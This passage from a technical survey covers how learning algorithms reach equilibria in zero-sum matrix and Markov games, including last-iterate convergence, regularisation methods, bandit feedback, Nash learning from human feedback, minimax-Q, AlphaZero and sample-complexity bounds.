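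Players can also reach a 1/*T* rate if each updates a hidden strategy and plays the average of all its hidden strategies so far. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, *t* times the payoffs in round *t* minus (*t* − 1) times the payoffs in the previous round gives exactly what each action would have earned against the opponent's latest hidden strategy. The players can therefore update their hidden strategies with optimistic multiplicative weights as if those strategies were facing each other, and the averages they play have the duality gap of 4 ln *n*/*T* from the previous section. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits this conversion to Cai and others (2025). It makes the current strategies converge, but it does not help with neural networks, since the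 players still have to compute the average.

### Why optimistic multiplicative weights can be slow

Optimistic multiplicative weights has a much better regret bound than optimistic gradient descent-ascent when there are many actions, but its last strategies generally converged more slowly in experiments by Wei and colleagues. Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2019 that these strategies converge in matrix games with a unique equilibrium, but only for extremely small step sizes and without a rate. Wei and colleagues proved a geometric rate with an ordinary constant step size, again assuming a unique equilibrium.

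Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, explain why with a 2 × 2 game. Each entry in the table is the first player's loss and the second player's gain, and δ is a small positive number.

| | Second player: Left | Second player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Top | 0.5 + δ | 0.5 |
| First player: Bottom | 0 | 1 |

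At equilibrium with δ = 0.01, the first player chooses Top with probability 0.990 and the second chooses Left with probability 0.495. When the first player almost always chooses Top, Left earns the second player only 0.01 more than Right, so the second player learns very slowly.

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the probability of Left has fallen to 0.3 by the time the probability of Top reaches 0.990. The probability of Left then needs more than 800 rounds to climb back to 0.495. Over those rounds, the first player loses about 0.1 less per round on average with Top than with Bottom, so Top's running total builds up a lead of about 84. Once the probability of Left passes 0.495, Bottom becomes the better row, but the first player keeps choosing Top until the lead is gone, which takes roughly another 800 rounds. By then the probability of Left is nearly 0.7 and the duality gap is about 0.2.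 Counting the latest payoff twice makes little difference, because it changes the total by only one round's payoff.

Later cycles are smaller, and the players eventually reach equilibrium. But when δ is ten times smaller, each of these stages takes about ten times as long. Cai and colleagues prove that for every small enough δ, the gap is still above a fixed constant at some round later than a constant divided by δ. So no bound on the gap that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

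Gradient steps avoid the problem because they update the probability directly. Once the probability of Bottom reaches zero, further rounds that favour Top don't change it, so it starts to rise as soon as Bottom becomes the better row. Cai and colleagues call such rules "forgetful". A rule that uses the same quadratic penalty as optimistic gradient descent-ascent but keeps running totals is as slow as optimistic multiplicative weights, which suggests that the totals cause the slowness. The theorem covers only fixed step sizes. Cai and colleagues conjecture that shrinking the steps would not help, and their simulations with adaptive steps show the same cycles.

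Orabona proved in June 2026 that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in the limit even when the equilibrium is not unique, in matrix games and in a wider class of games, if the step size is constant and small enough. Cai and colleagues had cited two earlier proofs for matrix games, but Orabona points out that one of them has a gap because it uses a derivative that does not exist where a probability is zero. ChatGPT helped find the missing argument for this boundary case. The theorem gives no convergence rate, which is consistent with the slow example.

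Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, study an extragradient form of multiplicative weights that takes a large trial step, close to a best response, and then a small real step. They prove a geometric rate with constants that depend on the game, and in their experiments the method matches and sometimes beats optimistic gradient descent-ascent. It also appears to be forgetful, but it lacks a regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. They say it is an open question whether any method has a geometric rate that depends only on the number of actions.

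### Adding a penalty

All of these methods need accurate payoffs. Forecasts based on the difference between two noisy payoffs can be mostly noise, and Zhang and Stella note that optimistic methods perform worse when payoffs are noisy. Large-scale training more often uses regularisation, which adds a penalty to the game.

A penalty can make the strategies converge in the first section's 2 × 2 game, where the first player's payoff is 1/5 + 5(*p* − 2/5)(*q* − 2/5), and *p* and *q* are the probabilities of Top and Left. Suppose each player is penalised for straying from an even mixture, so that the first player transfers (τ/2)(*p* − 1/2)² to the second, and the second transfers (τ/2)(*q* − 1/2)² to the first. The game is still zero-sum, but each player's payoff now curves downwards as that player moves away from its best reply, so small gradient steps spiral inwards to a single equilibrium.

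However, that equilibrium differs from the original game's, which is at *p* = *q* = 0.4. With τ = 1 it lies at *p* = 0.423 and *q* = 0.385, and its duality gap in the original game is 0.077. With τ = 0.1 it lies at *p* = 0.402 and *q* = 0.398, with a gap of 0.008. The weaker penalty gives a more accurate equilibrium but much slower convergence. With the best step size, the squared distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by about 4% per step at τ = 1, but by only 0.04% at τ = 0.1.

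A learner can deal with the shift by gradually reducing τ during training, but this makes progress slower and slower. Alternatively, it can keep τ fixed and move the reference strategy, which in this example was the even mixture. Once play settles, the resulting strategies become the new references and the process repeats. In the example with τ = 1, each move of the reference cuts the distance to the true equilibrium to about a fifth of what it was. After three moves the distance is less than a hundredth of the original, and the 4% speed stays the same.

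### Regularised Nash Dynamics

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a moving reference in Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method behind their Stratego program DeepNash. Let π be a player's strategy and ρ its reference. The method repeats the following steps:

1. Change the rewards. A player who takes action *a* pays the opponent τ ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)), and the opponent pays the corresponding amount for its own action. A player therefore pays for actions it uses more often than its reference does, and receives money for actions it uses less often.
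2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their strategies stop moving. In a matrix game, the learning rule is the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights. It would circle in the original game, but in the changed game it converges from any starting point that gives every action some probability.
3. Make the strategies from step 2 the new references and return to step 1.

In step 2, learning stops where each player's log-odds between two actions equal the reference's log-odds plus the payoff difference between those actions, divided by τ. When a player has only two actions, the log-odds of the one played with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

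Perolat and colleagues run the method on matching pennies with τ = 0.2 and references that choose Heads with probability 0.999. The first round ends with the matching player choosing Heads with probability 0.896 and the other player with probability 0.263. We can check the first number. Against 0.263, Heads earns the matching player 0.95 less than Tails, which lowers the log-odds of Heads by 0.95/0.2 = 4.7, from the reference's 6.9 to 2.2, a probability of about 0.9. By the same formula, the second round ends near 0.47 and 0.39 and the third near 0.48 and 0.50. The equilibrium is 0.5 for both players.

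Perolat and colleagues prove that these successive resting points converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that step 2 runs to completion, but DeepNash runs it for a fixed number of updates and then changes references gradually. The designer has to choose how strong to make the penalty and how often to move the reference. Zhang and Stella note that tuning both is difficult when the payoffs are unknown, and even harder when they change over time. They favour Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which need neither setting. When payoffs are noisy, however, they prove only that play settles in a region around equilibrium, and that this region grows with the noise.

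### Magnetic mirror descent

Regularised Nash Dynamics solves one penalised game after another. Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes the penalty in every update. The next strategy is the π that maximises

Σ π(*a*)*q*(*a*) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

where KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)), which is zero when the two strategies are equal and grows as they move apart. The terms have different jobs:

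- The first term is the expected payoff, where *q*(*a*) is what action *a* earns against the opponent's current strategy.
- The second is the penalty for moving away from the reference ρ, which the method's name compares to a magnet. Its strength is α.
- The third keeps the new strategy close to the current one, πₜ. A smaller step size η makes this term stronger.

Without the second term, the update is ordinary multiplicative weights. With it, the next probability of each action is proportional to

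(πₜ(*a*) × ρ(*a*)^(αη) × *e*^(η*q*(*a*)))^(1/(1 + αη))

For two actions, the new log-odds are the sum of the current log-odds, αη times the reference's log-odds and η times the difference in payoff, all divided by 1 + αη. Suppose a player has log-odds of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, the reference is an even mixture, αη is 0.02 and both actions earn the same. Multiplicative weights would leave the log-odds at 2, but the magnet lowers them to 1.96. This small pull in every round turns the outward spiral into an inward one if η is small enough for the given α.

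Zhang and Stella describe the limit as a quantal response equilibrium. When the reference is an even mixture, each player chooses actions with probability proportional to *e*^(payoff/α), so worse actions are less likely but still possible. In the first section's 2 × 2 game with α = 0.2, the probabilities of Top and Left are 0.418 and 0.387. As with any penalty, the designer can reach the true equilibrium by lowering α over time or by moving ρ.

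### Learning from one's own payoffs only

The results so far assume that players see what each of their actions would have earned. Under bandit feedback, where they see only the payoffs of the actions they took, averages of past play still approach equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, which is the best possible. The current strategies cannot converge as fast if the players learn independently, because a player who stays close to equilibrium gives the opponent very little information to learn from.

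Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove this with a pair of games. The first player loses 1 with the probability in the table and nothing otherwise. The number ε is small and may be positive or negative.

| | Second player: Left | Second player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| First player: Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The second player's equilibrium strategy is an even mixture whatever ε is. The first player should choose Top with probability 0.588 if ε is 0.05 and 0.435 if ε is −0.05, so the first player has to learn the sign of ε. But against an even mixture, both rows lose exactly half the time whatever ε is, so the first player's results contain no information about ε.

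If the second player chooses Left with probability 1/2 + *d*, then ε changes Top's chance of losing by 2*d*ε. Detecting this change takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/(*d*ε)². With *d* = 0.5 and ε = 0.05 this is about 400 rounds, but with *d* = 0.05 it is about 40,000. Last-iterate convergence requires *d* to approach zero. If *d* shrinks as *t*^(−1/4), the information collected in *T* rounds is proportional to ε²√*T*, so the first player cannot detect an ε much smaller than *T*^(−1/4). Its duality gap is then of the same order.

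This *T*^(−1/4) bound applies to the root-mean-square gap. The average gap can shrink faster, as *T*^(−1/3), because a few very bad rounds count for less in a plain average. Fiegel and colleagues reach that rate by having both players run an ordinary bandit learner in a randomly chosen fraction *r* of the rounds and play its average strategy in the others. The expected gap is then about *r* + 1/√(*rT*), and *r* = *T*^(−1/3) balances the two terms. The players need a shared random number so that they run the learner in the same rounds, and they still have to compute an average strategy.

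*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. With high probability, its algorithm keeps the gap below a constant times *t*^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, in every round *t* at once. The algorithm divides each observed loss by the probability of the action that produced it, which makes the estimates right on average. The drawback is that a loss of 1 from an action with probability 0.001 enters the update as 1,000.

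With multiplicative weights, such an estimate would cause a huge change. Fiegel and colleagues instead measure distance between strategies with the log-barrier, −Σ ln π(*a*), which becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. Each update then changes a probability by a proportion that does not depend on how small the probability is. The log-barrier also serves as the penalty, with a weight that shrinks roughly as *t*^(−1/4). They say the theoretical constants would be large but expect reasonable ones in practice.

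### What changes when players see each other's actions

A player who sees the opponent's actions as well as its own payoffs can estimate every entry of the payoff table. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the current strategies can then converge at the 1/√*t* rate. The players re-solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty only about log *t* times in *t* rounds, and play the solution until the next update.

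Estimating the table is harder than it sounds, because a player cannot simply drop bad actions. Hait and colleagues give a 3 × 3 game with the following amounts, which the first player pays the second:

| | Second player: 1 | Second player: 2 | Second player: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| First player: 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| First player: 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

Action 2 is terrible for either player because it loses 1 to action 1. But when both players choose action 3, the duality gap is 2ε, and they can find this out only by trying action 3 against action 2. Trying an action in a single-agent problem reveals how good it is, whereas measuring how exploitable a good strategy is in a game can require playing bad strategies.

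*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the bound of Hait and colleagues from *d*²/√*t* to √(*d*/*t*) for *d* actions per player, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better, because solving a game whose columns are all identical means finding the best of *d* actions, which takes *d*/ε² observations for an error of ε. Zhang's algorithm works in phases, each of which aims to halve the gap. In each phase, the players use averages of hidden strategies and the previous phase's result.

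The table compares these results. The last column is the number of rounds needed to reach a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions, so it shows only how the rates scale.

| What each player sees | Guarantee for current strategies | Best rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Every round, with high probability | *t*^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Own payoff | On average | *t*^(−1/3) | 1 million |
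| Own payoff and opponent's action | Every round, with high probability | *t*^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

In self-play, the designer can record both players' actions, so the last row applies. The slower rates apply to agents that learn separately, such as rival firms that cannot see each other's moves.

Some of these results extend beyond matrix games. The algorithm of Maiti and colleagues reaches a rate of *T*^(−1/4) when players choose from a continuous set, such as a range of prices, and see the exact payoff of the point they chose. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) reaches *t*^(−1/4) in Markov games, where the best earlier rate that held in every round was about *t*^(−1/9). Zhang's result requires that, whatever the players do, they can expect to reach every state from every other within some fixed number of steps. Many games do not satisfy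 this condition, including chess, where captured pieces never return.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Averaging is impractical for large language models. Developers usually train them on human comparisons by fitting a reward model, which scores each answer, and then training the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This works only if people's preferences fit a single ranking. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. These majorities can arise even if every individual has a consistent ranking, but no set of scores can place A above B, B above C and C above A.

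*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game instead. Two players each choose an answer to the same prompt, and the payoff is the share of people who prefer the first player's answer, minus one half. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, so its value is 0. In the example, the equilibrium chooses A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. When the equilibrium policy is compared with any other policy, people prefer its answers at least half the time on average.

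Playing the average of a thousand saved copies of a model with 70 billion weights would require about 140 terabytes of storage. Munos and colleagues therefore use a form of mirror descent whose last policy converges. Each player is penalised for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. Each update first mixes the current policy with the reference, then raises the probability of answers that people prefer to those of the mixed policy. The policies approach the equilibrium of the penalised game, which differs slightly from the equilibrium under people's actual preferences. Developers often want such a penalty anyway, to stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to win comparisons.

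Two 2025 follow-ups seek the equilibrium of the original, unpenalised game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* builds on magnetic mirror descent and periodically moves the reference policy so that the last policy approaches this equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization* uses trial steps and converges at a geometric rate in the penalised game and at a slower, polynomial rate in the original one. Both papers' guarantees cover exact or nearly exact updates to a table of probabilities, not updates to a neural network.

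The 2026 results on observed actions also apply in principle, because a system that shows a person two answers can observe both. Hait and colleagues and Zhang both mention preference learning as an application. But the bounds in these results grow with the number of actions, and here every possible answer is an action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 pieces, so a language model has to generalise from the few answers that people have compared.

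## How do agents learn equilibria in games with states when the rules are unknown?

Shapley's value iteration fills in a payoff table for every state and solves it as a matrix game, which requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) showed how an agent can learn the same tables from experience. Its algorithm, minimax-Q, is Q-learning with the maximum over next actions replaced by the minimax value of the next state's table.

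### Minimax-Q and grid soccer

Minimax-Q stores a number *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) for every state *s*, own action *a* and opponent's action *o*. This number estimates the discounted total reward if the players choose *a* and *o* now and play optimally afterwards. Each move brings a reward *r* and leads to a new state *s*′, and the learner then does three things:

1. It moves *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) a fraction α of the way towards *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), where *V*(*s*′) is its current estimate of the new state's value.
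2. It solves the table of numbers for state *s* as a matrix game, by linear programming. The optimal mixture becomes its policy in *s*, and the value of the table becomes *V*(*s*).
3. It reduces α slightly.

The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities, because next states occur with their true frequencies during play and small updates average over them. Suppose a state's table holds the payoffs of the first section's 2 × 2 game, and the step size α is 1/3. The learner plays Top against Left, receives 5, and the game ends. The entry for Top and Left rises from 2 to 3. Solving the updated table lowers the probability of Top from 2/5 to 1/3 and raises the state's value from 1/5 to 1/3. Ordinary Q-learning stores values only for the learner's own actions and uses the highest one as the state's value.

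Littman compared the two algorithms on a two-player soccer game played on a 4 × 5 grid. Each turn, both players choose to stand still or move one square north, south, east or west, and their moves happen in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player who was standing there. Carrying the ball into the goal scores one point, and the discount factor is 0.9. A defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block the attacker forever, so a good attacker has to randomise.

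Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. For each algorithm, one policy trained against random moves and the other against a second learner of the same kind. Littman then froze the policies and tested each against random moves, a hand-written policy, and a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained only to beat that policy. The table shows the percentage of completed games each policy won.

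| Frozen policy | Against random moves | Against the hand-written policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random moves | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random moves | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The first two tests would have favoured Q-learning with self-play, which beat the hand-written policy far more often than minimax-Q did. Littman found that the self-play policy had happened to learn a perfect defence against that one opponent. The challenger trained against the self-play policy beat it in every completed game. The minimax-Q policies also lost to their challengers more often than they won. An equilibrium policy would at least break even against any challenger, so they had not converged after a million steps.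 They may also have been more exploitable than the last column shows, since a Q-learning challenger need not find the best response.

In Minimax-Q, the learner must see the opponent's action to know which entry to update. It must also try every combination of state and actions infinitely often, while α shrinks slowly enough. This second requirement is harder to meet, because an opponent has no reason to cooperate and can keep play within a small part of the game. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he had no convergence proof in 1994 and later worked out sufficient conditions with Csaba Szepesvári.

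### Turn-taking games and AlphaZero

If only one player can act in a state, that state's table has a single row or column, and the solution is the entry that is best for that player. Finding it requires no linear programming or mixed strategy, so a turn-taking game in which both players see everything always has a deterministic equilibrium. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses the "negamax" form of the equations for such games, which expresses every value from the viewpoint of the player to move. If the only reward is the final result, the value of a position is the largest value of −*V*(*s*′) over the legal moves, where *s*′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who moved there.

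AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, relies on this. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations:

- Each simulated game goes down the tree, choosing at every position the move with the highest average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the network favours and that the search has rarely tried.
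- When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result. The program adds this estimate to the averages along the path, reversing its sign at each level.
- The program plays moves in proportion to how often the search tried them. Later it trains the network to predict these proportions and the final result.

The search usually picks better moves than the network alone, and the network learns to imitate it, so the next search starts from a better guess. As the search grows, it concentrates on one move, which is fine if a deterministic equilibrium exists. In a game like soccer, which has no deterministic equilibrium, it would produce a policy that a challenger can beat.

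*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) puts a matrix game at every node of the search tree, so that neither player sees the other's choice before acting. If the players were modeled as taking turns, the second would see the first's choice. Each entry in the matrix is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the position that the two actions lead to. The search solves these games by regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to the player's accumulated regret for not having always chosen it. Actions with negative regret get probability zero, so accumulated regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The average of these strategies approaches equilibrium at the 1/√*T* rate.

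The search stops at a fixed depth, where a learned value function estimates the expected payoff from the rest of the game. Becker and Sunberg also train functions to predict the regrets and average strategies, so that regret matching need not start from zero at every node.

They tested the method on a pursuit game between two vehicles, and on a game in which one satellite tries to keep another in view while the target hides behind the Earth or in its shadow. With 50 search iterations per move, search with learned values beat search without them by 0.60 points per game in the pursuit game, averaged over both roles. The version that also predicted regrets beat the one with only learned values by just 0.05 or so. In the satellite game, the full method beat plain search by 2.78 (standard error 0.34) and search with learned values by 0.73 (0.30).

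These head-to-head results do not measure how exploitable the policies are. Becker and Sunberg measured the duality gap only in a small pursuit game searched to depth five, where starting from earlier regrets cut the gap from 0.251 to 0.150. The advantage disappeared once the errors in those regrets and strategies reached 0.2. Both large tests used a single trained model, three actions per player and deterministic state transitions.

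### How much experience a learner needs

Sample complexity is the number of observed moves needed to guarantee a policy pair within ε of equilibrium. It depends on the number of states *S*, the players' action counts *A* and *B*, and the number of steps *H*, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 per step.

Learning is easiest with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state, step and pair of actions the learner asks about. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct method, which samples every combination equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated game as if it were the real one. It takes about *H*³/ε² samples for each of the *SABH* combinations, or *H*⁴*SAB*/ε² in total. This bound and all those that follow leave out constants and logarithms. The total grows in proportion to *AB*,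 which is 10,000 when each player has 100 actions.

Without a simulator, the learner must also reach the states it needs to learn about. One solution is to assume that unfamiliar parts of the game are good. R-Max, an early algorithm for zero-sum games that Littman prefers for its guarantees, gives every state it has rarely visited the highest possible reward. The learner either collects a high reward there or learns that the estimate was wrong. More recent algorithms add a bonus that shrinks as visits increase. Researchers call this approach optimism, but it is unrelated to the optimistic updates that count the latest payoff twice.

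In a zero-sum game, the first player's optimistic estimate of the value is an upper limit on it, and the second player's is a lower limit. Nash value iteration (Liu et al., 2021) estimates the transition probabilities and computes both limits. The difference between the limits bounds the duality gap, and it shrinks as the players visit the states where it is large.

### V-learning

Nash value iteration still learns about every pair of actions. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid this by storing only one value estimate per state and step, instead of a table. Each player also runs a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step. On the *t*-th visit to a state *s* at a given step, the player:

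1. chooses an action from the bandit algorithm's current mixture, receives a reward *r* and observes the next state *s*′;
2. moves its estimate *V*(*s*) a fraction (*H* + 1)/(*H* + *t*) of the way towards *r* + *V*(*s*′) + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to √(*H*³*A*/*t*) for a player with *A* actions;
3. reports *r* + *V*(*s*′) to the bandit algorithm as the action's payoff, which updates the mixture.

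The fraction in step 2 gives recent visits more weight than a plain average would. In a ten-step game, the hundredth visit counts for 10% instead of 1%. The extra weight helps because the early targets use poor estimates of the next state's value.

If both players have 100 actions, each needs to know only the average payoff of each of their own actions against the opponent's current mixture, which is 100 numbers instead of a table of 10,000. These averages change as the opponent learns, but the bandit algorithm's regret guarantee holds however the payoffs change. Neither player needs to see the other's actions. They reach an ε-approximate equilibrium after about *H*⁵*S* max(*A*, *B*)/ε² games, or *H*⁶*S* max(*A*, *B*)/ε² moves.

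*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) explains that the number of samples any algorithm needs must depend on max(*A*, *B*), the larger of the two players' action counts. If one player has only one action, the game becomes a single-agent problem for the other, and the known lower bound for that problem applies.

V-learning's final policy is awkward to use because the player has to store every mixture from training. The player picks a past game at random and, at each step, switches to the mixture it used on a randomly chosen earlier visit to the current state. A variant that never lets the value estimates rise outputs one mixture per state and step, but the players have to exchange some information at the end of training.

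### The best bounds

The table gives the number of observed moves, except in the last two rows, which give the number of expert data points. *C* measures how well the recordings cover the game.

| What the learner can do | Algorithm | Sufficient | Necessary for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a simulator about any state | Estimate the game, then solve it | *H*⁴*SAB*/ε² | *H*⁴*S* max(*A*, *B*)/ε² |
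| Ask a simulator about any state | Q-FTRL | *H*⁴*S*(*A* + *B*)/ε² | *H*⁴*S* max(*A*, *B*)/ε² |
| Play the game | V-learning | *H*⁶*S* max(*A*, *B*)/ε² | *H*⁴*S* max(*A*, *B*)/ε² |
| Play the game | Nash value iteration, ME-Nash-QL | *H*⁴*SAB*/ε², for small enough ε | *H*⁴*S* max(*A*, *B*)/ε² |
| Study recordings of equilibrium play | Copy the recorded moves | *H*⁴*S* max(*A*, *B*) *C*²/ε² | *C*/ε² |
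| Ask an equilibrium player for moves | MAIL-WARM | *H*⁷*S*³ max(*A*, *B*)³/ε² | 1/ε² |

With a simulator, the number of samples needed to learn an equilibrium is essentially settled. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) proved that the number needed by its algorithm, Q-FTRL, grows with *A* + *B*, where *A* and *B* are the two players' numbers of actions. The lower bound grows with max(*A*, *B*), and *A* + *B* is at most twice that. Q-FTRL works backwards from the last step, finalizing the values of each step before moving to the one before it. At each step, every player repeatedly tries each of its own actions in each state against an action drawn from the opponent's current mixture, and updates its own mixture by a form of multiplicative weights. Players who must play the game from the start cannot work in this order, because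 they have to pass through the early steps to reach the late ones.

For players without a simulator, V-learning's bound has an extra factor of *H*², and Nash value iteration's has an extra factor of min(*A*, *B*). Nash value iteration therefore has the better bound in long games with few actions. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) compare 13 algorithms for this setting in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, and none has a bound with both *H*⁴ and *A* + *B*.

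ME-Nash-QL matches the bound of Nash value iteration without storing transition probabilities. In a game with 100 states, 10 steps and 5 actions per player, it stores on the order of 25,000 numbers instead of 2.5 million. But its bound applies only after *SABH*¹⁰ moves, about 25 trillion in this game, while the formula in the table gives only 2.5 billion for ε = 0.1. The bound for Nash value iteration applies after *S*³*ABH*⁴ moves, about 250 billion here, and the bound for Q-FTRL has no such minimum.

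Li, Jiao and colleagues use Go as an example of a game in which *H*² is much larger than the number of actions, and put its number of states at 2^361, or more than 10^108. Every bound in the table except the lower bounds for expert data grows at least in proportion to *S*. These bounds are useful for comparing algorithms on small games, but they cannot explain why a neural network learns Go from millions of games, because that depends on how well the network generalises between positions.

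The last two rows concern a learner who sees an equilibrium player's moves but no rewards. The first section described a three-state game in which no amount of recorded equilibrium play is enough. Freihaut and colleagues show that how much recorded play is enough depends on *C*, the largest ratio between how often a state occurs when one player deviates from the equilibrium and how often it occurs in the recordings. *C* covers every deviation that is a best response to some strategy, even a foolish one. If such a deviation always reaches a state that appears in one recording out of 1,000, then *C* is at least 1,000. In the three-state game, *C* is infinite.

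A learner that can ask the equilibrium player for its moves avoids the dependence on *C*. MAIL-WARM first learns to reach each state by running an ordinary single-agent learner that is rewarded only for arriving there. It then asks the expert for its moves in the states that these policies visit. The best earlier method needed expert data proportional to 1/ε⁸. For ε = 0.1, that factor is 100 million, compared with 100 for MAIL-WARM. Cui and Du showed in 2022 that even recordings that include rewards must cover equilibrium play and also what happens when either player deviates while the other stays at equilibrium.

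### Low regret against any opponent

The regret guarantees that make average strategies converge to equilibrium in matrix games do not extend to Markov games, because low regret against an arbitrary opponent cannot be achieved in them.

For example, suppose a game has 20 steps and two rooms. At each step the learner chooses between two actions, and the opponent's hidden action determines which room each one leads to. Before every game, the opponent secretly picks at random which room will be good after each step. From the good room, only one action leads to the next good room, and the correct action at each step is the same in every game. The other action leads to the bad room, and from a bad room both actions lead to the next bad room. If the learner ends in the good room, it gains 1 and the opponent loses 1.

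The learner sees only a random sequence of rooms, so it learns nothing until it receives a reward, which happens only if all 20 actions are correct. One of the roughly one million possible action sequences would have won every game, so the learner's regret grows by nearly 1 per game for hundreds of thousands of games.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that when the opponent's actions are hidden, the regret over *T* games can be of the order of the smaller of √(2^*H* *T*) and *T*. Computation is a separate obstacle. Jin and colleagues point out that no computationally efficient algorithm has low regret in Markov games, based on a reduction from a problem about noisy data that computer scientists believe to be hard.

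The learner can still aim for the value of the game, which is 0 in the example because the opponent can always keep the learner's payoff at 0. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose shortfall from the value grows only as *T*^(2/3), whatever the opponent does. V-learning's guarantee avoids the problem by assuming that both players follow the algorithm. Its bandit algorithms have low regret within each state, and the value estimates settle at the last step first, then at each earlier step in turn.

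### Policy gradients without coordination

V-learning is uncoupled: each player learns from its own actions and rewards, without seeing the opponent's policy. Policy gradient methods can also work this way, and they are closer to what people use with neural networks. They are harder to analyze because a Markov game's payoff is not linear in a player's policy, and gradient dynamics cycle even in matrix games.

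*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) solves this by giving the players very different step sizes. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves its worst-case payoff, much as in Hoffman and Karp's strategy iteration. The method needs a polynomial number of games, but its guarantee covers only the slow player's policies, and only on average over training. Running the method twice with the roles swapped can give both sides of an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the game has some minimum chance of ending at every step, that both players keep trying random actions, and that the starting states cover the states that best responses reach. The last assumption removes most of the exploration problem that V-learning solves with bonuses.

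*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method in which both players learn the same way. Each player updates its estimates of its own actions' payoffs quickly and its estimates of the states' values slowly, so each state looks like a nearly fixed matrix game while the players adapt to each other. Neither player needs to know that it has an opponent. The method requires that play can get from any state to any other, and Jin and colleagues note that its guarantee is only asymptotic, so it sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

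*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest form of convergence of the three but assumes the most information. Each player uses optimistic multiplicative weights with an entropy term that rewards randomness, and updates its value estimates more slowly than its policy. The current policies converge at a geometric rate to the equilibrium of the game with this term added, which is close to a true equilibrium if the term is small enough. The analysis assumes that players know exactly what each of their actions earns against the opponent's current policy, so it bounds the number of iterations and does not address exploration or noisy samples.

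### Convex Markov games

In a convex Markov game, which Gemp and others introduced in 2024, a player's payoff depends on how often each state and action occurs over the whole game. This allows goals that are not sums of rewards, such as having a team of robots cover as much ground as possible, where a second visit to the same place is worth less than the first. The payoff must be concave in the player's own frequencies, so spreading out visits can earn more than repeating them. Ordinary Markov games are the special case in which the payoff is linear.

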